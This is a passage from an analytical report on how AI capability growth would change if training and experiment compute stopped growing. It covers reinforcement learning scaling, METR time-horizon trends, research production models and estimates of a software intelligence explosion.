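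| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 19 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 56 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 137 minutes |

Compute rose about threefold, or 1.6× a year, while the time horizon rose about 26-fold and doubled roughly every six months.

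The capability scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built can be used to remove the effect of that threefold increase in compute. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4, and by their estimate of compute's contribution, tripling it adds only 0.19 units. The other 0.86 units, over 2.4 years, come to 0.36 a year, somewhat above the 0.30 they found for frontier models in general. Uncertainty about GPT-5's compute alone makes anything from 0.28 to 0.44 a year plausible. All of these figures include the benefit of longer reasoning, so they overstate the improvement in training methods.

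Distillation could also explain some of the gain. OpenAI already had GPT-4.5 when it trained GPT-5 and could have used the larger model to write training data. Epoch AI raises this possibility in general terms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain is harder to attribute to distillation, because Amodei has written that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training. The model more than tripled GPT-4's time horizon with perhaps 30% more compute, before reasoning models existed.

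### The acceleration in 2024

Progress at the frontier got faster while the best models' training runs were growing slowly. Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record on its capabilities index. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a single date to their scores. Of the 5,000 possible dates it tried, April 8, 2024 gave the best fit. The top score rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

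The estimates are imprecise because they come from only 17 data points. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, the later rate was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one in 90% of them. Two lines also fitted better than one in 80% to 90% of the resamples, even after a penalty for the extra complexity. Epoch AI did not test a smooth exponential curve, in which progress speeds up gradually with no turning point.

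Other measures also show faster progress. Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several kinds of curve predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four metrics. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

The dates fit that explanation only loosely. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the best-fitting date and slightly after the end of its 90% range, which runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Part of the acceleration comes from a slow year before it, with the top score rising by less than two points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then reached 132 in May 2024 without the new reasoning training. Reasoning models account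 for most of the rise after September 2024, but they can't have started the acceleration if it began in April 2024.

### Whether the gain can be repeated

A developer gets the gain from first teaching a model to reason at length only once. After that, it can still increase reinforcement learning compute, let the model think for longer, or find better methods and training problems. Ord argues that increasing reinforcement learning compute has poor returns.

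The evidence comes mainly from charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3. On a competition mathematics test, using 100 times more compute for thinking raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. In o3's launch chart, the score rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Ord concludes that, for the same gain, reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude of extra compute as thinking time does. Ord also estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as text prediction.

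Ord then uses older estimates that 100 times more training compute helps about as much as 1,000 times more thinking. This implies that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the 100-fold increase in pre-training compute that used to separate one GPT generation from the next.

Developers could accept such poor returns because they started with very little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning grows from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute, the whole run grows by only 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the whole run 5.5 times larger. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 implied that the model had already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, though Epoch AI's estimate allows for a much smaller share. In November 2025, Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning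 ability from scaling that added little to total compute. After that, he expected further gains to require ever longer reasoning.

Epoch AI estimated that tripling post-training compute was initially at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, whereas by Ord's rule it would be worth only about 1.4× more pre-training. Ord counts the benefit of longer reasoning separately, which probably explains some of the difference. Ord's rule is also based on only a few charts from one company, most of them for a single mathematics test, because other companies keep their training curves secret.

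With a fixed training budget, the gain from shifting compute to reinforcement learning depends heavily on which side of this disagreement is right. Suppose a final run has 100 units of compute, with 99 for pre-training and 1 for reinforcement learning. If Ord's rule holds throughout, the best split is 75 to 25, and moving to it helps as much as multiplying pre-training compute by about 2.2. If tripling pre-training compute is as useful as tripling reinforcement learning compute, the best split is 50 to 50, and the equivalent multiplier is about 25. These simple calculations ignore ceilings and longer reasoning. In either case, a company can get the gain only once, because shifting compute beyond the best split takes too much away from pre-training.

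Epoch AI and Ord roughly agree on how far scaling reinforcement learning can go. Epoch AI cites an estimate that reinforcement learning compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to equal to it in eight months. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected the growth to last not much more than a year.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, found that as reinforcement learning compute grows, performance rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off toward a ceiling. The study also tested how common design choices affect the ceiling and the compute needed to approach it. Larger models had higher ceilings. A company that froze its pre-training could therefore expect diminishing returns from running the same reinforcement learning recipe for longer, and further gains would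 depend on finding recipes and problems that raise the ceiling.

### Final runs grew again in 2026

OpenAI kept improving its models for several months after GPT-5 without a complete new pre-training run. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* reports that the releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which preceded GPT-5.5 in April 2026, did not have a fully retrained base. Epoch AI's analysis has scores for only some of these releases. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 152, two points more than GPT-5 four months earlier. That is about 6 points a year, well below the recent trend of 15.5, although the error range for GPT-5.2 is wide enough that the true rise could have been faster.

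GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. The OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark said its training run was the company's largest and the first to use more than 100,000 chips for pre-training (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). This confirmed Epoch AI's forecast from a year earlier that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI scores Astra at 166 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 162.

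OpenAI's best score thus rose by 2 points in the four months after GPT-5 and by about 14 in the next nine months, when it trained new base models. This is some evidence that larger pre-training runs still matter a lot and that gains from post-training alone were slowing, but it is far from conclusive because OpenAI was also improving its reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits both pre-training and reinforcement learning. Clark said that the evaluations OpenAI monitors during pre-training improved more from Sol to Astra than from the previous model to Sol, which is more direct evidence that pre-training contributed.

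The new models also don't fit the expectation that further progress would mostly require longer reasoning. GPT-5.5 used fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 for the same programming tasks. On a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Astra also completes many tasks with less written reasoning, according to the Yicai report *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026). However, Ord's argument was about what happens when pre-training stops growing, and OpenAI's pre-training had started growing again.

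It is unclear how much the largest runs have grown. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, then a year old, as the largest known run, but companies now disclose so little that the list could easily be missing larger ones. OpenAI gave a chip count for Astra but no FLOP figure. If 100,000 chips as fast as an H100, which performs about 10^15 operations a second, ran at 30% of that speed for 100 days, they would perform 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Faster chips or a longer run would raise the total. You expected no pre-training run to reach 10^27 FLOP before 2027, and the published facts about Astra don't show whether its run did.

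### Research compute never stopped growing

All of these models came from companies whose total compute was growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and was on course to spend about $9 billion in 2025. Both figures include final training runs and are based on press reports of OpenAI's finances. If final runs cost about $500 million in each year, spending on the rest of research compute rose 1.9×, from $4.5 billion to $8.5 billion. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments.

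Spending is an imperfect measure of compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. But a dollar also bought more computation in 2025 than in 2024, and chip counts suggest that OpenAI's research compute grew faster than its spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total capacity rose from 386,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, and that about half of its 2025 compute went to research. Even if OpenAI had used all of its 2024 capacity for research, half of its 2025 capacity would be more than twice that amount. Some of the chips added in 2025 arrived too late to help with GPT-5.

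This growth probably contributed directly to GPT-5. Reasoning training takes a lot of trial and error, and OpenAI was short of compute for experiments even while its total compute was growing. If that total had stayed fixed, OpenAI would have had to run fewer experiments or take chips from its users, who were starting to use models that require more compute per answer.

The later cases have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about 3× a year and Anthropic's about 4×. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

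A freeze on the largest training run alone would therefore probably leave room for a year or two of fast progress, as long as developers could keep expanding experiments, reinforcement learning and thinking time. If the freeze covered the whole training run, including reinforcement learning, its easy growth would end sooner, and a company that had already balanced reinforcement learning against pre-training would gain little by moving compute between them. None of these developers had to improve its models with a fixed total number of chips, so we can't tell from their record how much of the progress they would have made if experiment compute had also been flat.

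## How research slows when experiment compute is also flat

Estimating progress on a fixed stock of chips requires a model of how research responds to compute. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker present the most explicit one in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, which examines how slower compute growth would affect the time horizons that the evaluation group METR measures.

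### From experiments to time horizons

In the model, a system's time horizon depends on its effective compute:

H ∝ (A × C)^γ

H is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of current methods. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent γ sets how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. The paper estimates it at about 0.454, so ten times more effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer.

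Efficiency itself comes from research. Here the paper borrows a law of motion for ideas that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

The left side is the speed at which A improves. X is experiment compute, which the paper writes as E. If λ is 1, doubling experiment compute doubles the speed of progress. If λ is lower, it less than doubles it, for example because experiments run side by side partly repeat each other. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g:

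g ∝ X^λ / A^β

Every improvement raises A and so makes the next percentage gain harder. Growth stays constant only if X^λ rises as fast as A^β, and in that steady state

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of X

with both growth rates in logs. Putting the two parts together, the horizon grows at γ times the sum of two terms, the growth of training compute and λ/β times the growth of experiment compute. If a company divides its research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, and halving one halves the other.

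Suppose λ/β is 0.95 and training and experiment compute have been growing equally fast. Under the formula, freezing only the largest training run cuts horizon growth to 0.95 / 1.95, or 49%, of its previous rate, so a horizon that doubled every seven months would double about every fourteen. If experiment compute stops growing too, steady-state growth falls to zero.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

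Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested the first part of the model on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but were built with nearly the same methods, so A is roughly fixed and only compute varies. If γ is constant, plotting log horizon against log compute should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. Horizons for the Llama models came from METR's tasks, in evaluations less careful than METR's usual ones, and the researchers inferred other horizons from benchmark scores.

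A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation within the groups, across 30 data points and a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same amount of text, so the ratio of text to model size varied between them. When the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, a single slope explained 94.9% of the variation.

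This is reasonable support for a stable link between compute and horizon, at least among models from 2024. It doesn't test the law of motion, because no research took place within a model family. The most important claim for flat compute is that new ideas run out when experiment compute stops growing, and that claim therefore rests on an economic analogy and on the fact that compute and horizons have grown together. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker note that other models with a constant γ would pass the same test.

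The slope also gives an estimate of software progress. Dividing horizon growth by γ gives the growth of effective compute, and subtracting the growth of training compute leaves the growth of A, about 3.5× a year (95% range 1.9× to 37×). Because this estimate uses the horizons of leading models, catch-up gains affect it less than they affect estimates based on how little compute small models need to match old scores. But it also includes the effect of anything that lengthened horizons and is missing from the compute estimates, such as longer reasoning.

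### Forecasts under a slowdown

For their forecasts, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which the news site The Information reported in 2025. In these projections, compute keeps growing at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. The researchers assumed that growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 rate, and that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 pace.

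Under this scenario, models reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than under the simple trend. The delay is longer because horizons at 80% reliability start shorter, so more of the growth needed to reach one month happens in the slow period after 2028.

One variant of the forecast lets γ decline as compute grows, to reflect the flattening at the top of the Llama and Qwen plots. It fits the data slightly better, explaining 97.2% of the variation, and delays a one-week horizon at 50% reliability by seven years, compared with two years in the main version. With data from only two model families, it is hard to know whether the flattening is real, but small departures from a straight line evidently have large effects on the forecast dates.

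None of these forecasts assumes flat compute. They describe a company whose compute keeps growing, only less quickly.

### When all research compute stops growing

The steady-state formula implies that software progress would fall to zero on the first day of a freeze, which is too abrupt. Researchers would still have their chips and would keep finding improvements, at a declining rate. The paper can ignore this transition because fast-growing inputs return the model to its steady state within months. In a complete freeze, all further software progress happens during the transition. The following results are calculated from the law of motion and do not appear in the paper.

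With X fixed, g is proportional to 1/A^β, so each 1% rise in A lowers the growth rate by about β%. Since A rises at rate g, this means

dg/dt = −β g²

The solution, with g0 as the growth rate at the moment of the freeze, is

g(t) = g0 / (1 + β g0 t)

and the total gain after t years is

A(t) / A(0) = (1 + β g0 t)^(1/β)

If λ = 1 and β = 1.05 (so λ/β is about 0.95), and efficiency initially grows 3× a year (g0 = ln 3, or 1.10), the growth rate halves in just over ten months. Efficiency improves 2.1× in the first year, 1.5× in the second and 1.2× in the fifth. The total gain after five years is about 6×, compared with 243× under constant growth. After ten years it is 11×.

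A 6× gain in efficiency would make the time horizon about 2.3 times longer under the paper's estimate of γ, whereas five years of doubling every seven months would make it 380 times longer.

The result depends on parameters that nobody has measured well. Historical growth rates give only the ratio λ/β, but the path after a freeze also depends on β itself. The table keeps the growth of experiment compute before the freeze at 3.2× a year, as the worked example implies, and varies the other assumptions.

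| Yearly gain before the freeze | λ | β | Gain in the first year | Gain over five years | Five years without a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1 | 1.05 | 2.1× | 6.2× | 243× |
| 3× | 0.5 | 0.53 | 2.4× | 13× | 243× |
| 6× | 1 | 0.64 | 3.3× | 20× | 7,776× |
| 1.6× | 1 | 2.45 | 1.4× | 2.2× | 10× |

If λ is 1, five years of flat compute deliver a third of the progress, in log terms, that constant growth would have delivered. This fraction doesn't depend on the starting rate, because β g0, which sets how quickly growth declines, equals λ times the earlier growth of experiment compute. A field that relied on rapidly growing experiments therefore slows quickly once they stop growing. If λ is 0.5, the fraction rises to 47%. Parallel experiments surely overlap somewhat, so λ is probably below 1, and the 6× figure is more likely too low than too high if the rest of the model is right.

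### Adding human researchers

In an appendix, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker model research as depending on staff as well as compute. They give staff an exponent of 0.67 and compute an exponent of 0.33, keep λ/β at 0.95, and assume that staff grows 1.6× a year, as OpenAI's did in the data they cite. They calculate that halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45% rather than 50%.

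The difference matters more in a complete freeze, because staff growth keeps progress from slowing toward zero. Software growth settles at 0.95 × 0.67 × ln 1.6 ≈ 0.30 in natural log terms, or about 1.35× a year.

However, the appendix seems to have the two exponents swapped. It cites *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), where 0.67 is the weight of compute. Ho and Whitfill derived that weight from compute's share of research spending, which they guessed to be between 59% and 75%, reasoning that a company will spend more on whichever input contributes more. With the remaining 0.33 as the weight of staff, progress settles near 1.16× a year.

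If efficiency starts out growing 3× a year and λ is 1, the total gain over five years is about 13× with the paper's exponents and 9× with the exponents reversed, compared with 6× if staff has no effect. With either set of exponents, efficiency would still be growing faster than its long-run rate in the fifth year.

If staff grew about 2.3× a year, as Ho and Whitfill estimate OpenAI's has since late 2022, the lower of the two long-run rates would rise to 1.3×. But a company with a fixed number of chips has less reason to hire. If its staff grew 1.6× a year, ten times as many researchers would be sharing the same chips after five years. The appendix notes that the same investment pays for both staff and compute, so a slowdown in one would probably come with a slowdown in the other.

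### How much research depends on compute

Leaving labor out of the main model simplifies it but rules out any scenario in which better researchers, or more of them, make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker acknowledge that their forecasts hold only if compute is the bottleneck, or until AI systems can speed up research without more compute.

The data don't settle whether hiring more researchers can make up for a lack of compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two models to figures on staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In one, researchers and compute are strong substitutes, so a company could make up for a shortage of chips by hiring. The other assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI models. In that model, researchers and compute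 are strong complements, and extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra compute.

The second model's law of motion may overstate how much flat compute would slow progress, because it counts FLOP without distinguishing more experiments from larger ones. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it uses at least 1% as much compute as the largest training run. If the largest run and the experiment budget both grow 4× a year, the company can run the same number of informative experiments every year, and all the extra compute goes into making them larger. Freezing both would leave that number unchanged, so under this assumption research never depended on growth in experiment compute.

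Less extreme formulas fall between the two estimates. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard formula in which labor and compute are moderately complementary. With compute fixed, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress about thirtyfold, whereas they would add nothing under the compute-only law. Tom Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that AI labor has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without any acceleration in compute, which counts against the strictest bottleneck views. Davidson still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later.

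Companies might also search for different kinds of algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that past algorithms may have worked best in large training runs because companies expected their compute to keep growing and had little reason to look for methods that make better use of a fixed amount. A long freeze would give them one. Academic groups, which can't afford large runs, already do some of this work. If the search succeeded, past progress would be a poor guide to β, since the new direction might contain many ideas that are easy to find. Nobody has tested this at the scale of a frontier company.

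### Parameters from one company

The value of 0.95 for λ/β is based on OpenAI alone. Ho and Whitfill divided the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research inputs. In natural logs, the growth figures were 1.1 for software efficiency, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff. Weighting compute by 0.67 and staff by 0.33 gives 1.15 for inputs, and 1.1 / 1.15 is about 0.95. If compute were the only input, λ/β would be 0.85 and the five-year gain would fall from 6.2× to 5.5×.

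A larger problem is that the 1.1 is the natural log of the familiar 3× a year, which is the efficiency gain for matching a given level of performance and may differ from the gain at the frontier. If efficiency at the frontier has been improving 1.6× a year, λ/β is about 0.4; if 6× a year, it is about 1.6. We can use the law of motion to calculate how fast progress would decline after a freeze, but not to correct a wrong starting rate.

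OpenAI's progress also draws on ideas from universities and competitors, and academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's. Counting academic staff and compute would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimated return. When Ho and Whitfill instead used the number of published papers as the input, their central estimate of λ/β for language models was above 1, with a very wide range.

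A later calibration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a return of about 1. It assumes that software efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, and Whitfill worked on this paper too, so its agreement with the earlier estimate adds little evidence. The spending data behind the horizon forecasts are also uncertain, because Whitfill, Snodin and Becker reconstructed OpenAI's compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, and had to guess which chips the company used, how heavily it used them and what it paid for them.

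### Time horizons since the forecast

The forecasts extend a trend in which horizons doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its set of tasks and found the same doubling time, 196 days, for the whole period since 2019. But the horizons of recent models were growing much faster than that average. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, calculated that horizons were growing about 10× a year, compared with about 3× before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable part of training compute.

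That slowdown had not happened by November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is still 10× a year. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about one hour for the best models of March 2025. If that pace continued, horizons would reach one working month, or about 167 hours, around September 2027. The simple trend in the 2025 paper reached that length in 2029.

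This counts against a constant relation between compute and horizon. Horizon growth has nearly doubled in log terms, so by the paper's main formula compute growth should have nearly doubled in log terms too, for instance from 4× a year to 15×. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic has grown only 3× to 4× a year. The evidence does not refute the forecast of a slowdown, because the compute slowdown it depends on has not happened.

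The other way to keep γ constant is to assume that software progress is far faster than every estimate made for frontier models. If training compute grows 5× a year and γ is still 0.454, a horizon growing 10× a year implies that efficiency improves about 32× a year. More likely, the horizon now responds more strongly to effective compute than it did in 2024. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks would have this effect, as would compute missing from public estimates. Epoch AI found that the acceleration it measured was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically.

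The time horizon is an uneven scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models of mid-2024 had horizons in that range, which makes a γ estimated from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 unreliable for longer tasks. But this unevenness can't explain how fast horizons have grown recently, because the leading models had left that range by early 2025.

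Measurement error doesn't explain it either. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but this remains untested.

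It is more doubtful that the trend describes ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. This growth record covers only four months at one company, but it suggests that some of the acceleration is specific to tidy tasks with checkable answers.

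If horizons rise more steeply with effective compute, a freeze would slow their growth less, but would still slow it. If efficiency has been improving 3.5× a year and training compute 5× a year, a horizon that grows 10× a year implies a γ of about 0.8. Five years of flat compute, with the same 6× gain in efficiency as before, would then make the horizon about four times as long, instead of 2.3 times. At the current pace, with compute still growing, models gain that much in a little over seven months.

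## Whether AI researchers can make up for flat compute

The strongest case for continued progress on a fixed stock of chips is that AI systems running on those chips could do the research. AI systems already write much of the code at the companies that build them. If they took over the research entirely, each gain in efficiency would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, who would find the next gain sooner. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that this feedback could outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Progress would then speed up with no new hardware, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion. The previous section's calculation of a freeze leaves out this feedback, because research in it depends only on compute and human staff.

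### The returns to software research

The returns to software research, r, determine whether the feedback speeds up progress or lets it fade. This is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles.

Suppose a field has spent 100 units of effort so far, AI systems now do all the research, and each doubling of efficiency doubles how many AI systems the company's chips can run. If r is 1, the next doubling takes 100 more units of effort and the one after that takes 200. The number of AI systems has doubled in between, so both doublings take the same time. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

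| r | Effort for three successive doublings | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41, 59, 83 units | 12, 8.5, 6 months |
| 1 | 100, 200, 400 units | 12, 12, 12 months |
| 0.5 | 300, 1,200, 4,800 units | 12, 24, 48 months |

Above 1, each doubling comes faster than the last. Below 1, growth continues but fades.

This example assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. In practice they partly repeat each other and share the same compute for experiments, so the pace changes more gently in both directions. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use the formula

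next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

where p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the AI workforce suddenly doubles. Their central value for p is 0.3. An r of 2 then makes each doubling take 90% as long as the last, and an r of 0.5 makes it take 123% as long.

### Forethought's estimates

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after a company fully automates its AI research. They assume that 30 equally capable AI systems replace each human researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labor by 900. All compute for AI development stays constant, including compute for experiments.

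Automating AI research first brings a one-time jump in the speed of software progress. Five AI researchers in a survey expected overall progress to become 2 to 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of 5. If software accounts for half of progress, that implies software progress would become about 10 times faster. Another estimate, based on researchers' guess that they would work 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, was 21 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8. They chose low values partly because weaker AI systems will already have found the easiest improvements by then.

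They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2. They also let r fall steadily as software approaches its physical limits, which they place 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. Four of those orders of magnitude come from a comparison with the human brain, which performs perhaps 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning, while the first fully automated AI researcher might need 10^28 FLOP of training. The rest come from guesses about how far learning could improve on the brain, for example through better data. The largest documented gain they cite is two orders of magnitude in three years, so the upper end of the 6-to-16 range has little support.

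With these inputs, they find about a 60% chance that at least three years of overall AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. Overall progress normally comes from growing compute as well as better software, so with compute flat, three years of it would take six years' worth of software progress.

The initial jump matters more than the acceleration. At the median values, r drops to 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limits, or just under two orders of magnitude, and progress then starts to slow. Under the formula, the pace would rise less than a third above the initial eightfold jump. The jump also helps when r is low. With an r of 0.4, software would double about eight times in the first year, compared with four times a year before automation. Eight doublings are roughly as much progress as a normal year with growing compute. In the second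 year, software would double only about twice.

AI researchers could therefore make up for flat compute without an explosion. A large jump in research speed could do it for a year or so, but r determines how long the effect lasts.

### The efficiency rate behind r

Davidson and Houlden start from the efficiency of training image classifiers, because they found no better data. They then make five adjustments to reach their median of 1.2.

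| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Doublings of training efficiency per doubling of researchers, in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI researchers | 2.8 |
| Post-training improvements | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| The size of available hardware stops growing | 1.7 |
| Ideas become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The adjustments influence the final r more than the data do. The first doubles r, a compromise between estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 instead would make the final r almost exactly 1.

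The cut for hardware size is meant to remove easy improvements that researchers may have found each time larger hardware became available. Davidson and Houlden estimate this cut by replacing a 9-month doubling time for efficiency with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, which removes 44% of the yearly log gain. But the 16-month figure is itself a catch-up rate.

Because r is the growth in efficiency divided by the growth in research effort, both in logs, removing part of the efficiency gain reduces r by the same proportion. The median r stays above 1 only if at least 83% of the assumed gain would also advance the frontier. If half of it would, the median falls to 0.6 and the probability that r exceeds 1 falls from 58% to 27%. If a third would, that probability is 8%.

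These cuts may be too large for image classifiers, because catch-up statistics can miss breakthroughs at the frontier, as Hernandez and Brown argued, and distillation probably plays a smaller part in their figures than in rates for recent language models. Catch-up gains can also help the feedback loop, because distillation can let the same chips run more AI researchers at close to the level of the best existing model, though it can't make them more capable than that model. Davidson and Houlden include distillation in their estimate of r from running costs alone, which is between 1 and 2. A full forecast would need one r for the number of AI researchers and another for their capability.

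Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks estimates of r have errors in both directions. Some estimates use a 3× yearly efficiency gain, and replacing it with Ho's own 10× would roughly double r. Most of these estimates also count gains from running a few scale-dependent methods at larger sizes as gains from research, and correcting this lowers r. Ho concludes that an explosion is less likely than it seemed before, but still possible. The upward correction should be smaller for frontier progress, because the 10× rate includes catch-up gains.

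### The compute bottleneck

An AI researcher with a fixed stock of chips can think of many more experiments than it can run. Developers often need tests near full scale to learn whether an idea works, and adding researchers doesn't reduce the compute those tests need. Scale-dependent methods also give their largest gains only in training runs too large for the developer's chips.

With the weights in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (0.67 for compute and 0.33 for labor), the first limit cuts the effective r to a third of its usual value when only AI labor grows. The table applies this to several rates of efficiency growth, using their figures for the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute.

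| Yearly efficiency gain | r if labor and compute both grow | r if only labor grows |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| 3× | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 6× | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 20× | 2.6 | 0.9 |

The value in the last column would exceed 1 only if efficiency had been improving more than 30× a year, which is faster than any central estimate in Epoch AI's survey. If sustained research strictly requires more of both inputs, no value of r produces an explosion without more compute.

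Davidson and Houlden reach a higher figure partly because they give labor and compute equal weight. Unlike Ho and Whitfill, they also count improvements in capability and post-training as extra labor. Adding those two adjustments to the 3× row raises its last value from 0.32 to about 0.9, still slightly below 1. Davidson and Houlden calculate that a 900-fold increase in labor would initially make software progress 15 times faster. With Ho and Whitfill's weights, it would be about 6 times faster. So even with a strong bottleneck, software progress would become much faster at first and then slow down.

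One reply to the bottleneck argument is that better algorithms also increase the number of experiments researchers can run. If training a model of a given capability takes half as much compute, the same chips can train twice as many, so both inputs to research grow together. This reply works for experiments that aim at a fixed capability, but less well for tests near the size of the largest run, because a better algorithm doesn't let a company run more of those on the same chips.

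Davidson and Houlden reply that the number of near-frontier tests a company could run didn't grow in the past either, so they lower r only from 4 to 3 when experiment compute is flat. Whitfill and Wu's estimates conflict, so it remains unclear whether such a small reduction is justified.

AI researchers might also look for gains that don't need scale. They could find many methods that work equally well at every size, or a few whose benefits are large at today's size. They could improve training data or build better practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Ho thinks new algorithms of this kind are hard to find, because otherwise people would already have found them, but that the bottleneck may be weaker for data. Ho puts the chance of an extreme outcome, where automated research improves software by five orders of magnitude in a year, at about 15%.

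Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that even millions of AI researchers could also be limited by how well they can split up a problem, coordinate and recombine the results. Some steps have to happen in order, and experiments take time to finish. Training time may be less of an obstacle. When Davidson and Houlden had the company in their model use part of its efficiency gains to shorten its training runs as progress sped up, their results hardly changed.

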